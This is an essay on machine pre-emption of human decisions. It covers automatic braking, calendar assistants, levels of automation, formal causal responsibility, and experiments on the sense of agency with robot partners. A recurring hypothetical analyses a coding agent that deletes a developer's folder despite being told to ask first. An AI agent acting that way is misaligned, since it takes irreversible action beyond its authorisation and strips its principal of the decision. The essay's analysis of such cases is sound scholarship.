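# Agency, responsibility and consent when a machine acts before a person chooses

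## What it means for a machine to act before a person chooses

People increasingly share tasks with machines that can act without waiting for them. A machine's act is a *pre-emption* when it settles a matter in a shared task before the person who was supposed to decide it has decided. For example, a car may brake for an obstacle that its driver has not yet noticed, or an assistant program may accept a meeting while the calendar's owner is still deciding whether to go.

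When a machine acts before a person chooses, whether the act is still the person's own is a question about *agency*, the capacity to act on one's own intentions. In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish authorship from the sense of agency. *Authorship* is the fact that an act came from a person's own intention, whether or not it feels that way to her. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Acting before a person chooses also raises questions of moral responsibility and consent. *Moral responsibility* concerns who is a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for an explanation because of an act or omission. *Consent* is the permission by which a person makes rightful an act that would otherwise wrong her. People normally consent to a proposal they have heard, but a machine that acts first has made no proposal, so any permission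 must have been given earlier.

### Three conditions

A machine's act must meet three conditions to count as a pre-emption. First, the task is shared and contains a *decision point*, a moment when a particular person has the right to choose or others expect her to. Second, the machine acts before she has decided. Third, its act removes or changes her options, so she can no longer do something she could have done, or can do it only by first undoing something.

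"Shared" control can mean either of two arrangements that engineers distinguish. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in calling them sharing of control and trading of control. A driver and a lane-keeping system share control when both apply torque to the steering wheel at the same time. A pilot and an autopilot trade control when they take turns being in charge of a function, with only one in charge at any moment. A machine can act before a person chooses under either arrangement.

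Decision points also shift during a task. In Inagaki's example, airline pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff, may hand over vertical navigation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take either back for the descent. An autopilot turn just after takeoff would therefore take a decision away from the pilots, while the same turn in cruise would not. Inagaki uses the example to argue that designers must settle who does what *and when*. For the same reason, nobody can tell in advance from a list of a machine's functions which of them will pre-empt somebody.

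Several similar kinds of behaviour each fail at least one of the conditions. A calendar assistant that displays "You are free on Thursday. Accept?" makes a recommendation, and its owner still chooses. One that puts the "accept" button first and colours it green nudges her by arranging the options so that people tend to pick one of them, while leaving the others available. A pre-ticked box is also a nudge as long as nothing happens until the person presses the button, but a default that takes effect by itself at midnight is not. If the owner has already said yes and the assistant sends the reply, it carries out her choice. If she has declined this meeting and the assistant accepts it anyway, it overrides her choice, and if she has told it never to accept anything on a Thursday, it disobeys an instruction.

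Overriding and disobedience are in one way easier to judge than pre-emption, because they contradict a decision that has already been made. After a pre-emption there is no such decision, and the owner might well have gone on to accept.

The categories in the list are not always easy to tell apart. Inagaki discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots pulled up immediately when the ground-proximity warning sounded but failed to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki thinks that an automatic mechanism to retract it could have prevented the crash, and that such a mechanism would have been reasonable, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together. Nobody would have asked for the retraction, but it would have carried out a choice already made, because the pilots had plainly decided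 to climb. This conclusion depends on how safely intention can be inferred from thrust, and at Cali the inference was about as safe as such inferences get. Software that accepts an invitation because the owner has accepted the last nine from the same sender has much weaker grounds, because it is only predicting a choice that the owner has not yet made.

One act can also both disobey an instruction and pre-empt a decision. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to ask before it deletes anything, and the agent deletes a folder without asking. It has disobeyed the instruction, and it has deleted the folder before the developer could decide whether to keep it.

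### Four cases and four timings

Four cases together cover most of the difficulties of pre-emption. They differ in how close the machine is to the person's body, how much time there is, and how easily she can reverse the result.

In one case, a person wears electrodes on her forearm and plays a game in which she must tap a touchscreen when a target appears. A small current contracts her finger muscles, and the finger taps a fraction of a second sooner than she would have managed alone. In another, a car with automatic emergency braking stops for a pedestrian. In a third, a software calendar assistant accepts a meeting for its owner. In the fourth, a developer asks a coding agent, a program that edits and runs code on the developer's behalf, to repair a broken build, and the agent deletes a folder of files in the process.

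Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe a personal assistant, much like the one with the calendar, whose user asks it to organise a busy week. They write that rescheduling a routine appointment may be acceptable but cancelling an important meeting may not be, and that an assistant that asks for confirmation every time stops being useful. In their scenario, the assistant can pre-empt the user's choice even within a task she assigned, which the definition alone could obscure. People often delegate the gathering of information but expect to make the consequential decisions themselves, and they seldom say where one ends and the other begins.

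The cases also differ in when the machine steps in. A machine may act before the person has formed any intention. When the car brakes, the driver is checking her mirror and has no intention about braking, so the act neither fits nor conflicts with one.

A machine may instead act between intention and movement. The driver has seen the pedestrian and is moving her foot to the pedal, or the player has decided to tap but has not yet moved her finger. This timing is the hardest to classify. If she has fully made up her mind, the device only carries out her choice sooner. But people can drop an intention quite late, and in a game of reactions the exact moment of the tap is part of what the player is choosing. The device pre-empts whatever she could still have changed when the current flowed.

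Some machines announce an act and then wait for a limited time, called a *veto window*, during which a person can stop it. The calendar assistant might send a note at noon saying that it will accept the invitation at five. If the owner reads the note and deliberately lets the time pass, she has chosen to accept. If she is still deciding at five, or never opened the note, the assistant acts before she has chosen. The assistant's log is the same in all three cases.

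Finally, the person may be absent. The developer has gone to lunch, and she learns about the folder when she returns. Designers of software agents now plan for work done while the user is away. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes two design choices. One is whether an agent does its processing during "interaction time" or "sleep time". The other is how far it may go by itself, which can mean preparing material without showing it, suggesting something for review, or executing without further confirmation. If the agent only prepares a list of deletable files over lunch, the developer can still choose whether to delete them.

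### The ten levels of automation

Engineers have had a ten-level scale for dividing authority between people and computers since the 1970s. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and Mirsky and colleagues still call it canonical. The table paraphrases a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki reprints. The right-hand column applies the definition of pre-emption to each level, assuming the decision was the person's to make.

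| Level | What the computer does | Can it pre-empt the person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | No |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives | No |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | Only if she cannot get at the discarded ones |
| 4 | Suggests one | No |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if she approves | No |
| 6 | Gives her a limited time to veto, then acts | Yes, if the time runs out before she decides |
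| 7 | Acts, then always informs her | Yes |
| 8 | Acts, then informs her if she asks | Yes |
| 9 | Acts, then informs her if its own program so determines | Yes |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores her | Yes |

The distinction that matters is between levels 5 and 6. If the person does nothing, the machine acts at level 6 but not at level 5. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she finds out afterwards, which affects her chances of repairing the damage but not the fact that the machine acted before she chose.

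The traffic alert and collision avoidance system in airliners issues advice to climb or descend, which pilots should start to follow within five seconds. Inagaki nevertheless puts it at level 4, because pilots may disregard advice they are sure is wrong and because the system cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. It therefore cannot act before they choose. Automatic emergency braking can, because it applies the brakes itself. A car that brakes without first warning the driver is at about level 7. One that sounds a warning and gives the driver a second to respond is closer to level 6, although a second is very little time to veto the braking.

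A machine can rank high on the scale without pre-empting anyone, though. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure many times a second without the driver's approval, but they don't pre-empt the driver, who was never going to choose each pulse. The scale measures how much authority the machine has, not whose decision it was to make.

A single number can also be too coarse to describe a whole machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The coding agent could read and analyse files at level 10 but delete them only at level 5. Automating the earlier functions can also affect a person's choices. Inagaki mentions that on some aircraft, when sensors detect an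 engine fire during takeoff, the fire bell stays silent until, for example, the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since it reached the takeoff decision speed. The pilots still take every action, but the delayed alarm means they find out later that they have something to decide.

The phrase *human in the loop* covers several levels of this scale. It means a design in which a person must approve, or can stop or correct, what the machine does. Software makers often use it more narrowly, for approval alone. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes a program that pauses for a person's approval before the agent uses a tool, unless the program's checks already permit the action. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, written for users of a to-do list, gives the example of an automation that stops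 before a bulk deletion, shows the question "Delete 12 completed tasks?" and waits for an answer. Both designs are at level 5 when they pause for approval. The term applies equally well to a design with a veto window, which is at level 6, so the label alone does not show whether the person decides before the machine acts.

### Acting without a prompt

Researchers who build software agents call machines that act unasked *proactive*, but they disagree on what the word covers. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people apply it to simple reminders and recommendation systems, which work differently from systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) describes proactivity as an artificial agent's capacity to take initiative appropriately without an explicit human prompt. *Context* (2026) gives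 a looser formal definition, which an ordinary alarm clock nearly meets: an agent is proactive if it produces output either when a user writes to it or when a preset condition becomes true.

Two other definitions from 2026 exclude the alarm clock. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines an intervention as proactive only relative to what the user has already specified. The system must add something that the specification does not entail, such as a new subgoal, a time to act or a commitment to some outside action. It must have had alternatives, including silence, and must have selected the intervention based on its estimates of what the user wants, the situation and the consequences. Its objective must also include a benefit that the user would endorse or that the shared task calls for. An alarm clock starts the interaction, but the user chose the time when she set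 it, so the clock has nothing left to select.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion by first defining a command. A command comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, directs the agent to act, and calls for the act now. A standing rule therefore "authorizes but does not command". Behaviour is proactive when no command prompted it and the agent's own appraisal of the situation cleared a threshold. That threshold generally rises with risk, uncertainty and how disruptive an interruption would be, and falls with urgency. A thermostat also crosses a threshold without a command, but the threshold is fixed and the response is wired in, with no appraisal. Ferreira calls such behaviour "triggered", a category separate from both the commanded and the proactive. Behaviour can still be proactive if a clock tick starts the appraisal,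 because the tick does not determine what follows. Zargham and colleagues list thermostats that learn a household's routines among proactive systems, but a thermostat that learns a schedule and then runs it by rote would probably fail Ferreira's test.

These definitions describe what happens in the machine, but pre-emption depends on whether the person has decided yet. A machine can meet the definitions without pre-empting anyone, and the reverse is also possible. A car that brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a fixed distance is merely triggered on Ferreira's account, yet it pre-empts the driver. An employer's rule that accepts every invitation for which a slot is free likewise pre-empts the owner of the calendar. The case is harder if the owner wrote the rule herself, because she has decided about a class of meetings but not about this one. Whether that decision is enough depends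 on what *standing consent*, permission given in advance for a class of acts, can cover.

Much proactive behaviour pre-empts nobody. Tang and colleagues say an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act. The user can reject assistance, in their sense, and only acting commits resources or changes the world outside the conversation. Ferreira imagines an assistant that overhears its user promise a colleague a revised report by Friday. It notes the obligation, blocks out preparation time earlier in the week and drafts an outline of the report, but leaves the sending to her. The note and the outline keep all her options open. The blocked-out time is more doubtful, because colleagues who look at her calendar will now find her busy. If she meant to plan that week herself, the assistant has pre-empted her in a small and easily reversible way that Ferreira's framework permits.

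A single task can include both commanded and proactive behaviour. In Ferreira's example, an agent sends a report on request, which is commanded, and also flags a scheduling conflict it has noticed, which is proactive. The developer commanded the coding agent to repair the build, but its deletion of the folder could have been either. If the repair required deleting the folder, her instruction arguably covered the deletion. If it did not, the agent deleted the folder on its own initiative, and her order to fix the build is no evidence that she had decided anything about the files.

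## Whose action it is when the machine moves first

Suppose the driver has seen the pedestrian, and her foot is already moving towards the pedal when the car brakes by itself. The car stops roughly where she would have stopped it. Whether the machine has performed her action for her, only a little early, depends on what makes an event somebody's action and on how much the machine contributes to a result that would have happened anyway.

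### Acting for a reason

Many philosophers hold that an action is something a person does intentionally, for reasons of her own. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that a person acts intentionally when it makes sense to ask her "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate the view with a man sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can answer that he is drawing a robot, and he can then give a further reason for drawing it. He also knows what he is doing, and why, without watching his hand to find out. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*.

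Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action, since someone can have a good reason for doing something and yet do it for a different one. He later pointed out that a reason can cause a movement without making it intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so badly that he loses his grip. His desire causes him to let go, which gives him what he wanted, but he does not let go intentionally.

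In the tapping game, the player may have decided to tap before the current contracts her muscles. Her finger then makes the movement she wanted, but she can't truthfully say that she tapped in order to hit the target, because the device moved her finger before she acted on her decision. A more sophisticated device might detect her intention and fire because of it, so that her intention was one of the causes. Her tap would still resemble the climber's slip unless she also controlled whether and when the finger moved. A movement can be a person's own action even when electronics help produce it. When someone closes an artificial hand by tensing the muscles of her forearm, the grasp is her action, because the hand follows her as she tightens, loosens or stops.

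The driver's case is simpler. An action is a particular event, and she never pressed the pedal. The machine brought about the result she intended, so she got it without doing it herself. Similarly, if a friend posts a letter that a woman was about to post, she hasn't posted it. The calendar's owner likewise has a meeting that she would have accepted but did not accept.

The driver may still be the author of the braking, though indirectly. If she switched the system on so that it would brake when she was slow to react, she can explain why her car brakes for pedestrians. But she lacks practical knowledge of this particular stop, which she discovers when the seat belt tightens.

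How much a person can explain also depends on how one describes the act. The developer can explain why the coding agent was working on the build, because she asked it to. But she may be no more able to explain why the folder is gone than the artist in another of Zhang and Varshney's examples is able to explain his drawing's shading. He uses an AI tool for part of the drawing and can say only that the AI rendered the shading that way. Repairing the build was the developer's project, but it doesn't follow that deleting the folder was her act, even if the agent did both in a single run.

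### Causes that cut off a backup

If the driver did not stop the car, presumably the machine did. But she would have stopped it anyway, so it is hard to say what the machine contributed.

Philosophers of causation use the word "pre-emption" in a different sense, called *causal pre-emption* here. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case where two routes might each have been enough to produce an outcome, but only one operates and something prevents the other from doing so. This differs from pre-empting a decision. If the driver was looking in her mirror and would never have braked, the car acted before she chose, but there was no second route for it to prevent. If she had already decided to brake and her foot was moving, the car pre-empted her braking but not her decision. Both kinds of pre-emption occur together when she was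 still undecided and would have decided to brake.

The obvious test of causation is to ask whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume and credit David Lewis with its most influential modern version, published in 1973. If we apply the test crudely to the car, we get the absurd result that nothing caused it to stop. Without the automatic braking, the driver would have braked and the car would have stopped anyway, so by this test the automatic braking did not cause the stop. The driver didn't cause it either, because she never touched the pedal.

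Lewis dealt with such cases by arguing that one event causes another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. In the last moments before the car stops, it is too late for the driver's foot to help, so the stop depends on the pressure the automatic system is then keeping in the brakes. That pressure depends on the system having triggered, so a chain links the triggering to the stop, and the machine is a cause after all.

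Chains of dependence don't always identify the cause, though. Halpern and Pearl take an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which two fires advance on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Most people would call fire A the cause, but the outcome does not depend on fire A even indirectly, because only the destruction of the house ends the threat from fire B.

Halpern and Pearl therefore ask whether the effect depends on the cause under some *contingency*, meaning with certain other facts held fixed or altered. For example, if firefighters had arrived in the time between the two fires, the house would have survived without fire A. Choosing contingencies is difficult because, if we may imagine fire A away, the house's burning also depends on fire B, which never touched it. So they allow only contingencies that do not interfere with the actual causal process.

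### The braking car, step by step

Halpern and Pearl represent a situation by variables and by equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. Four variables are enough for the car, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- M: the car brakes by itself
- R: the driver is ready to brake
- D: the driver brakes
- S: the car stops in time

The driver brakes when she is ready and the car has not already braked, so D = 1 exactly when R = 1 and M = 0. The car stops if either of them brakes, so S = 1 exactly when M = 1 or D = 1. In the actual case, M = 1, R = 1, D = 0 and S = 1. If we change M to 0 and recompute D and S, D becomes 1 and S stays at 1, which is the absurd result again.

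On Halpern and Pearl's definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome when it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the outcome must have happened. Second, one must be able to divide the variables into a group Z, which contains the supposed cause and the process leading from it to the outcome, and a group W, which contains everything else. There must be some values for W that pass two tests:

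- With W at those values, removing the cause removes the outcome.
- With the cause in place, setting W or any part of it to those values leaves the outcome intact, even if one returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "the car braked and the driver sneezed" would also qualify.

For the car, W contains R and D, held at their actual values (the driver was ready and did not brake). If M is set to 0, nothing brakes the car and S becomes 0, so the stop depends on the automatic braking when we hold fixed that the driver did not brake. The second test is met automatically because every variable in W already has its actual value. The cause is a single event with no part to remove, so the car's braking caused the stop.

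Holding the driver's foot still is legitimate, even though she would certainly have moved it, because she didn't actually move it and the pedal played no part in the stop. The same definition also excludes her readiness as a cause, since it was a backup that never operated. If the car had not braked, her readiness would have made the difference between stopping and not stopping, so it passes the first test. It fails the second, which allows us to return D to its actual value of 0 while M is still 0, because the car then doesn't stop.

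All this depends on having D in the model. Without it, the equation becomes S = 1 when M = 1 or R = 1, so the car and the ready driver play identical roles and both count as causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first. A model that records only who threw cannot distinguish her throw from Billy's, so it must also include whose rock hit. An investigator has the same problem if the crash log shows an active braking system and an alert driver but not the position of the pedal. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model a virtue, because it focuses the argument on whether the model is good.

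The definition is disputed. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a principle that any theory should respect to match the ordinary understanding of pre-emption. Halpern later modified the definition so that other variables may be held only at their actual values. This change doesn't affect the result for the braking car, because the calculation above used only actual values.

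### How much the car contributed

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*, a technical term that does not mean moral responsibility. The degree is 0 if an event is not a cause of the outcome and 1/(k+1) if it is. Here k is the smallest number of variables in W that must be changed from their actual values to satisfy the second condition, across all possible divisions and settings.

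The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters must change sides before any one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.

For the car that brakes first, nothing in W has to change, so k = 0 and the car's braking has degree 1. The driver's braking has degree 0 because it did not happen. If the driver and the car brake at the same moment, and either would have been enough, the stop depends on the car's braking only when D is changed from 1 to 0. That is one change, so k = 1 and the car's braking has degree 1/2, as does the driver's by the same reasoning. On a wet road where stopping the car takes both, removing either one prevents the stop, so each has degree 1.

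| Situation | The car's braking | The driver's braking |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes first, and the driver would have braked | 1 | 0 |
| Both brake at once, and either is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both brake at once, and the car needs both | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the top row is open to dispute because it relies on imagining that a ready driver fails to brake when her car does not. Chockler and Halpern consider a version of the definition that excludes unreasonable settings, such as one in which Billy throws and misses even though they stipulate that his aim is perfect. If the driver's failure is excluded on the same grounds, the stop depends on the car only when R is changed to 0, making her unready. That one change reduces the car's degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 in their introduction and 1 in the detailed calculation, which drops to 1/2 under the restriction. For real drivers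 the higher figure seems better, since alert people do freeze or hit the wrong pedal, and their braking, unlike Billy's aim, is not stipulated to be perfect.

The 1/2 figures in the middle row are less secure. Under Halpern's modified definition, the driver's foot has to stay on the pedal when we remove the automatic braking, so the car still stops. Neither act alone is then a cause, and only the two together count as a cause.

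These numbers add up to 2 on the wet road, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also depend on which of the driver's acts we consider. Suppose we add a variable for whether she switched the braking system on that morning, and the car cannot brake by itself unless she did. With D held at 0 as before, the stop depends on the switch. Her switching it on therefore has degree 1 even though her foot did nothing, and this is the causal side of being an author at one remove.

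The degrees of responsibility do not measure blame. A driver who was about to brake and a driver who was asleep both score 0 for the pedal, though we would judge them differently. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, while accepting that moral questions seem to need both. They define a *degree of blame* as the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible beforehand, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame still measures only expected causal contribution, so it does not settle who is morally responsible.

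### Grey Walter's slide projector

With the car, we can at least point out that the driver's foot never reached the pedal. In the early 1960s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter reportedly built a machine that acted on the brain activity leading up to a movement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes it in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and in a 1992 paper on the timing of consciousness, written with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne.

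Walter had patients with electrodes implanted in their motor cortex, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. He wanted to test whether certain bursts of activity there initiated intentional actions. Each patient looked at slides and pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. The patients didn't know that the button was a dummy and that the amplified signal from the electrode advanced the projector. They were startled, and reported that the projector moved on just as they were about to press the button but before they had decided to. They then found themselves pressing it anyway, worried that the slide would advance twice.

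There was no causal pre-emption, although the patients thought the machine had acted before they did. The dummy button was not a backup, because pressing it would have done nothing without the signal from the electrode. By the simplest test, the slide's advance therefore depended on the burst of brain activity, which has degree 1. The burst in the patient's own brain was fully a cause of the change, yet she denied having decided on it and found out about it by looking at the screen. On Anscombe's account, changing the slide was not her intentional action, so a high causal score for an event in someone's brain is not enough to make the result that person's action.

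On one reading, the burst was the decision and the patients noticed it late, so they made the change without feeling that they had. On another, the burst was only preparation, which they could still have abandoned, and the projector pre-empted them. Benjamin Libet's 1983 study is consistent with both readings. According to *Volition and the Brain*, it found that brain activity began to build up on average 635 milliseconds before a voluntary movement, while people reported the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. A later game, described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, bears more directly on the choice between the readings. A computer predicted button presses from brain signals, and players had to cancel a press when they saw a stop signal. If a player cancels in time, the preparation has occurred without the act, and a machine that had acted on the prediction would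 have acted for someone who in the end did not press.

Dennett and Kinsbourne think the dispute has no answer at this timescale. In their view, a patient's brain expects to see the slide change a certain time after it starts the press, and an early change sets off an alarm, which the patient experiences as events in the wrong order. The delay needed to prevent the alarm would show when the brain expects feedback, not when the decision became conscious. They deny that it became conscious at an exact moment. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether a device that acts a few hundred milliseconds early acts before the person has decided. This would matter for the electrodes in the tapping game, but hardly for the calendar assistant, whose owner may take all afternoon to decide.

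The projector story is weak evidence. Dennett and Kinsbourne cite only a talk that Walter gave at Oxford in 1963. They give no number of patients or measured delays, and they say that Walter apparently never ran the obvious follow-up, which was to vary the delay until the effect disappeared. *EEG Negativity in Fixations Used for Gaze-Based Control* dates the device to 1964, calls it the "wish switch" and relies on later authors. Other retellings, such as the blog post *On free will-6* (2010), add no independent support because they quote Dennett's book. Walter's group did publish an important study in 1964, but according to *The passive CNV*, it was about the brain activity that precedes an expected event. The projector story is best treated as an anecdote about a possible experiment, which is useful for testing definitions whether or not the patients said what Walter reported.

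### Whether a shared plan makes the act "ours"

People who work together often say "we did it" about something only one of them did. If the driver and her car are partners, perhaps the braking belongs to both.

On Michael Bratman's influential account, two people who share an intention to paint a house each intend that they paint it together. Each also intends that they do so because of the other's intention and through individual plans that fit together. All of this is common knowledge between them. If one insists on red all over and the other on blue all over, their plans don't fit. The account doesn't require a group mind. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, similarly find no good evidence that a single collective feeling of control replaces people's separate ones when they act together.

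An emergency brake does not meet Bratman's conditions because it has no intentions. The driver can intend to get home safely with its help, as she can with the help of her headlights, but that makes the braking part of her own plan, not part of a plan she shares with the brake.

The coding agent is harder to dismiss as a partner. Bratman characterises intentions largely by their role in settling what to do, excluding incompatible options and prompting further planning about means. A program that breaks "repair the build" into steps and sticks to them plays part of this role. Zhang and Varshney nonetheless deny that such a tool can be a partner. Following the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, they hold that joint action requires each participant to be conscious of the other's understanding of what they are doing together, and that an AI system has no consciousness. They give little argument for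 this, and somebody who identifies intentions by their role in planning need not agree.

Even if the agent had intentions, that would not settle whose action the deletion was. Suppose a human colleague had deleted the folder while the developer was at lunch. The two shared an intention to repair the build, but they had no shared plan for the folder, because she had not yet decided what to do with it. The deletion was his own step in a joint project. If she had been content to leave such details to him, they could fairly say "we deleted it", but then the choice would not have been hers in particular, and he would not have pre-empted anyone. A shared plan therefore makes an early act joint mostly when the act pre-empts no one's decision.

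The human colleague can give a reason for deleting the folder, which the machine may be unable to do. Zhang and Varshney use the idea of *epistemic deferment*, which they take from Laurence, another philosopher who builds on Anscombe. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know what the manoeuvre is for, but he acts intentionally as one of the crew because he can refer the question "Why?" to a captain who does know. The developer can likewise refer anyone who asks about the folder to her colleague. She can also refer them to the coding agent, which will probably produce an explanation, but Zhang and Varshney would count that as a simulation of giving reasons. If they are right, the agent's deletion had a cause and served a task that the developer had set, but nobody had a reason for deleting that folder.

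## How control feels when a machine can act first, or does

A person may feel that she did something when a machine actually did it before she could. She may also feel less in control of something she did entirely by herself, because a machine could have acted instead. Researchers have produced both effects in simple games, the first with electrodes that moved a participant's finger before she could, and the second with partners that could stop a balloon before she did.

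### Ratings and temporal binding

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants to rate how much control they felt after each round of a game. A participant's answer depends on what she thinks the question is about. It could mean control over the outcome (such as how many points she loses), the movement of her finger, or the decision whether to move and which way. A driver who brakes on ice decides to brake and moves her own foot, but she doesn't control where the car ends up. If an electric current had pushed her foot down just after she decided to brake, she would have made the decision without controlling the movement.

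When a participant is asked to rate her control, she already knows how things turned out, and her rating may partly reflect what she thinks she deserves credit for. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure, *temporal binding*. When a person intentionally presses a key and causes a tone, the press seems to her a little later, and the tone a little earlier, than they would if the press were unintentional or had not caused the tone, so the interval between them seems shorter. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, asked participants to hold down the space bar for as long as an interval had seemed to last, and divided that time by the true interval. Someone who holds the bar for 720 milliseconds after an interval of 800 scores 0.9, and a lower score means stronger binding.

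Binding is the apparent shrinking of the time between an action and its effect, and researchers disagree about what it measures. Buehner argued in 2012 that causation produces it and that intention is unnecessary. In support, Le and colleagues cite experiments that found binding in chains of causes and effects where nobody acted intentionally, and a 2019 study that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements. A 2024 study found the contrary. Defenders of the measure reply that it still works if experimenters keep causation constant by comparing intentional action with a closely matched condition that lacks intention, and attribute only the remaining difference to intention.

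The dispute matters for machines that act before a person does. When an electric current bends a player's finger onto a touchscreen, the tap still causes whatever happens next. If binding tracks causation, it could stay strong even though she had no control over her finger.

The two measures don't reliably agree either. Some studies have found that they diverge, and at least one that they coincide. Le and colleagues explain the divergence with a two-step account of agency that Synofzik and colleagues proposed in 2008. On this account, people have a background feeling of causing an event, which needs no reflection, and also form an explicit judgement about how much control they had. Le and colleagues take binding to measure the feeling and ratings to measure the judgement, but if Buehner is right, binding doesn't measure either one.

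### A partner who could have acted

The driver might see the pedestrian and brake a moment before the car would have braked by itself. Psychologists call this *interfered agency*, meaning that she acts while an independent partner could act instead.

Frederike Beyer and colleagues studied how much control people feel when a human partner can also act, in experiments published in 2017 and 2018. Participants had to press a button to stop a ball rolling down a slope on a screen before it crashed off the end. In some rounds they played alone. In others they believed that a person in the next room could also stop the ball, although a program played the partner's part. Participants reported less control when the partner could act. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, stress that this happened even when participants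 knew that they had caused the outcome.

Beyer's explanation is that having a partner makes it harder for a person to choose an action, because they also have to consider what the partner might do. Earlier experiments had found that people feel less control over the results of actions they find hard to select. Brain scans in the 2018 study offer some support, showing more activity in the precuneus, a region involved in thinking about other minds, when people had a partner. If this explanation is right, the sense of agency should fall when the partner seems to have intentions, but not when a mere mechanism might intervene.

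Ciardo and colleagues tested this prediction with Cozmo, a small toy robot. Thirty people sat facing it and watched a balloon inflate towards a pin on a screen between them and the robot. They could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. They lost up to 60 points for stopping it, with smaller losses for later stops, and between 80 and 100 if it burst. If Cozmo tapped its own cube first, they lost nothing, so they had a reason to wait. The researchers programmed the robot to step in on 60% of the shared rounds, and then only if the balloon had gone through 90% of its inflation without a tap. In solo rounds, Cozmo moved away from its cube and went into sleep mode.

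After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 8. In rounds where they had stopped the balloon themselves, ratings averaged 6.50 when they played alone and 6.23 when Cozmo could have acted. The drop is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Participants gave lower ratings when they lost more points, but they lost slightly fewer points in the rounds with Cozmo, so worse results cannot explain the drop.

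Perhaps these participants were accurate, because they did have less influence over whether the balloon burst. Cozmo was ready to tap, so the balloon might have survived without them, just as the car would have stopped without the driver pressing the pedal.

A second experiment counts against this reading. Thirty other people played the same game with two air pumps. They learned that the new pump would inflate the balloon until it burst, while the old one sometimes broke down first. The old pump was as likely to save the balloon as Cozmo had been, at the same point and again without a penalty. If people were only reporting the presence of a backup, their ratings should have fallen with the old pump too, but the averages did not differ significantly (5.82 with the new pump and 5.72 with the old one). In a third experiment, with 26 people, Ciardo and colleagues replaced the robot in one session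 with a human partner whose face was hidden. Ratings fell from 6.58 when people played alone to 6.28 when they had a partner, and the fall did not differ significantly between human and robot partners.

Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control when they attribute intentions to the partner. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison with the pump is weaker than it looks. Ratings fell by 0.27 with the robot and 0.10 with the pump, in different people, and the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the falls differ. Participants also stopped the balloon earlier with the old pump and gave lower ratings throughout that experiment, perhaps because a faulty pump made them distrust the whole apparatus. In the third experiment, participants' questionnaire answers about how lifelike and intelligent Cozmo seemed did not predict how much control they had felt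 beside it.

### A partner with no body

Ciardo and colleagues suspected that Cozmo's body mattered, because a program without one cannot handle physical objects. Le and colleagues tried a partner with no body. In their online experiments, they introduced participants to "Bobby", which appeared on the screen as a smiling emoji.

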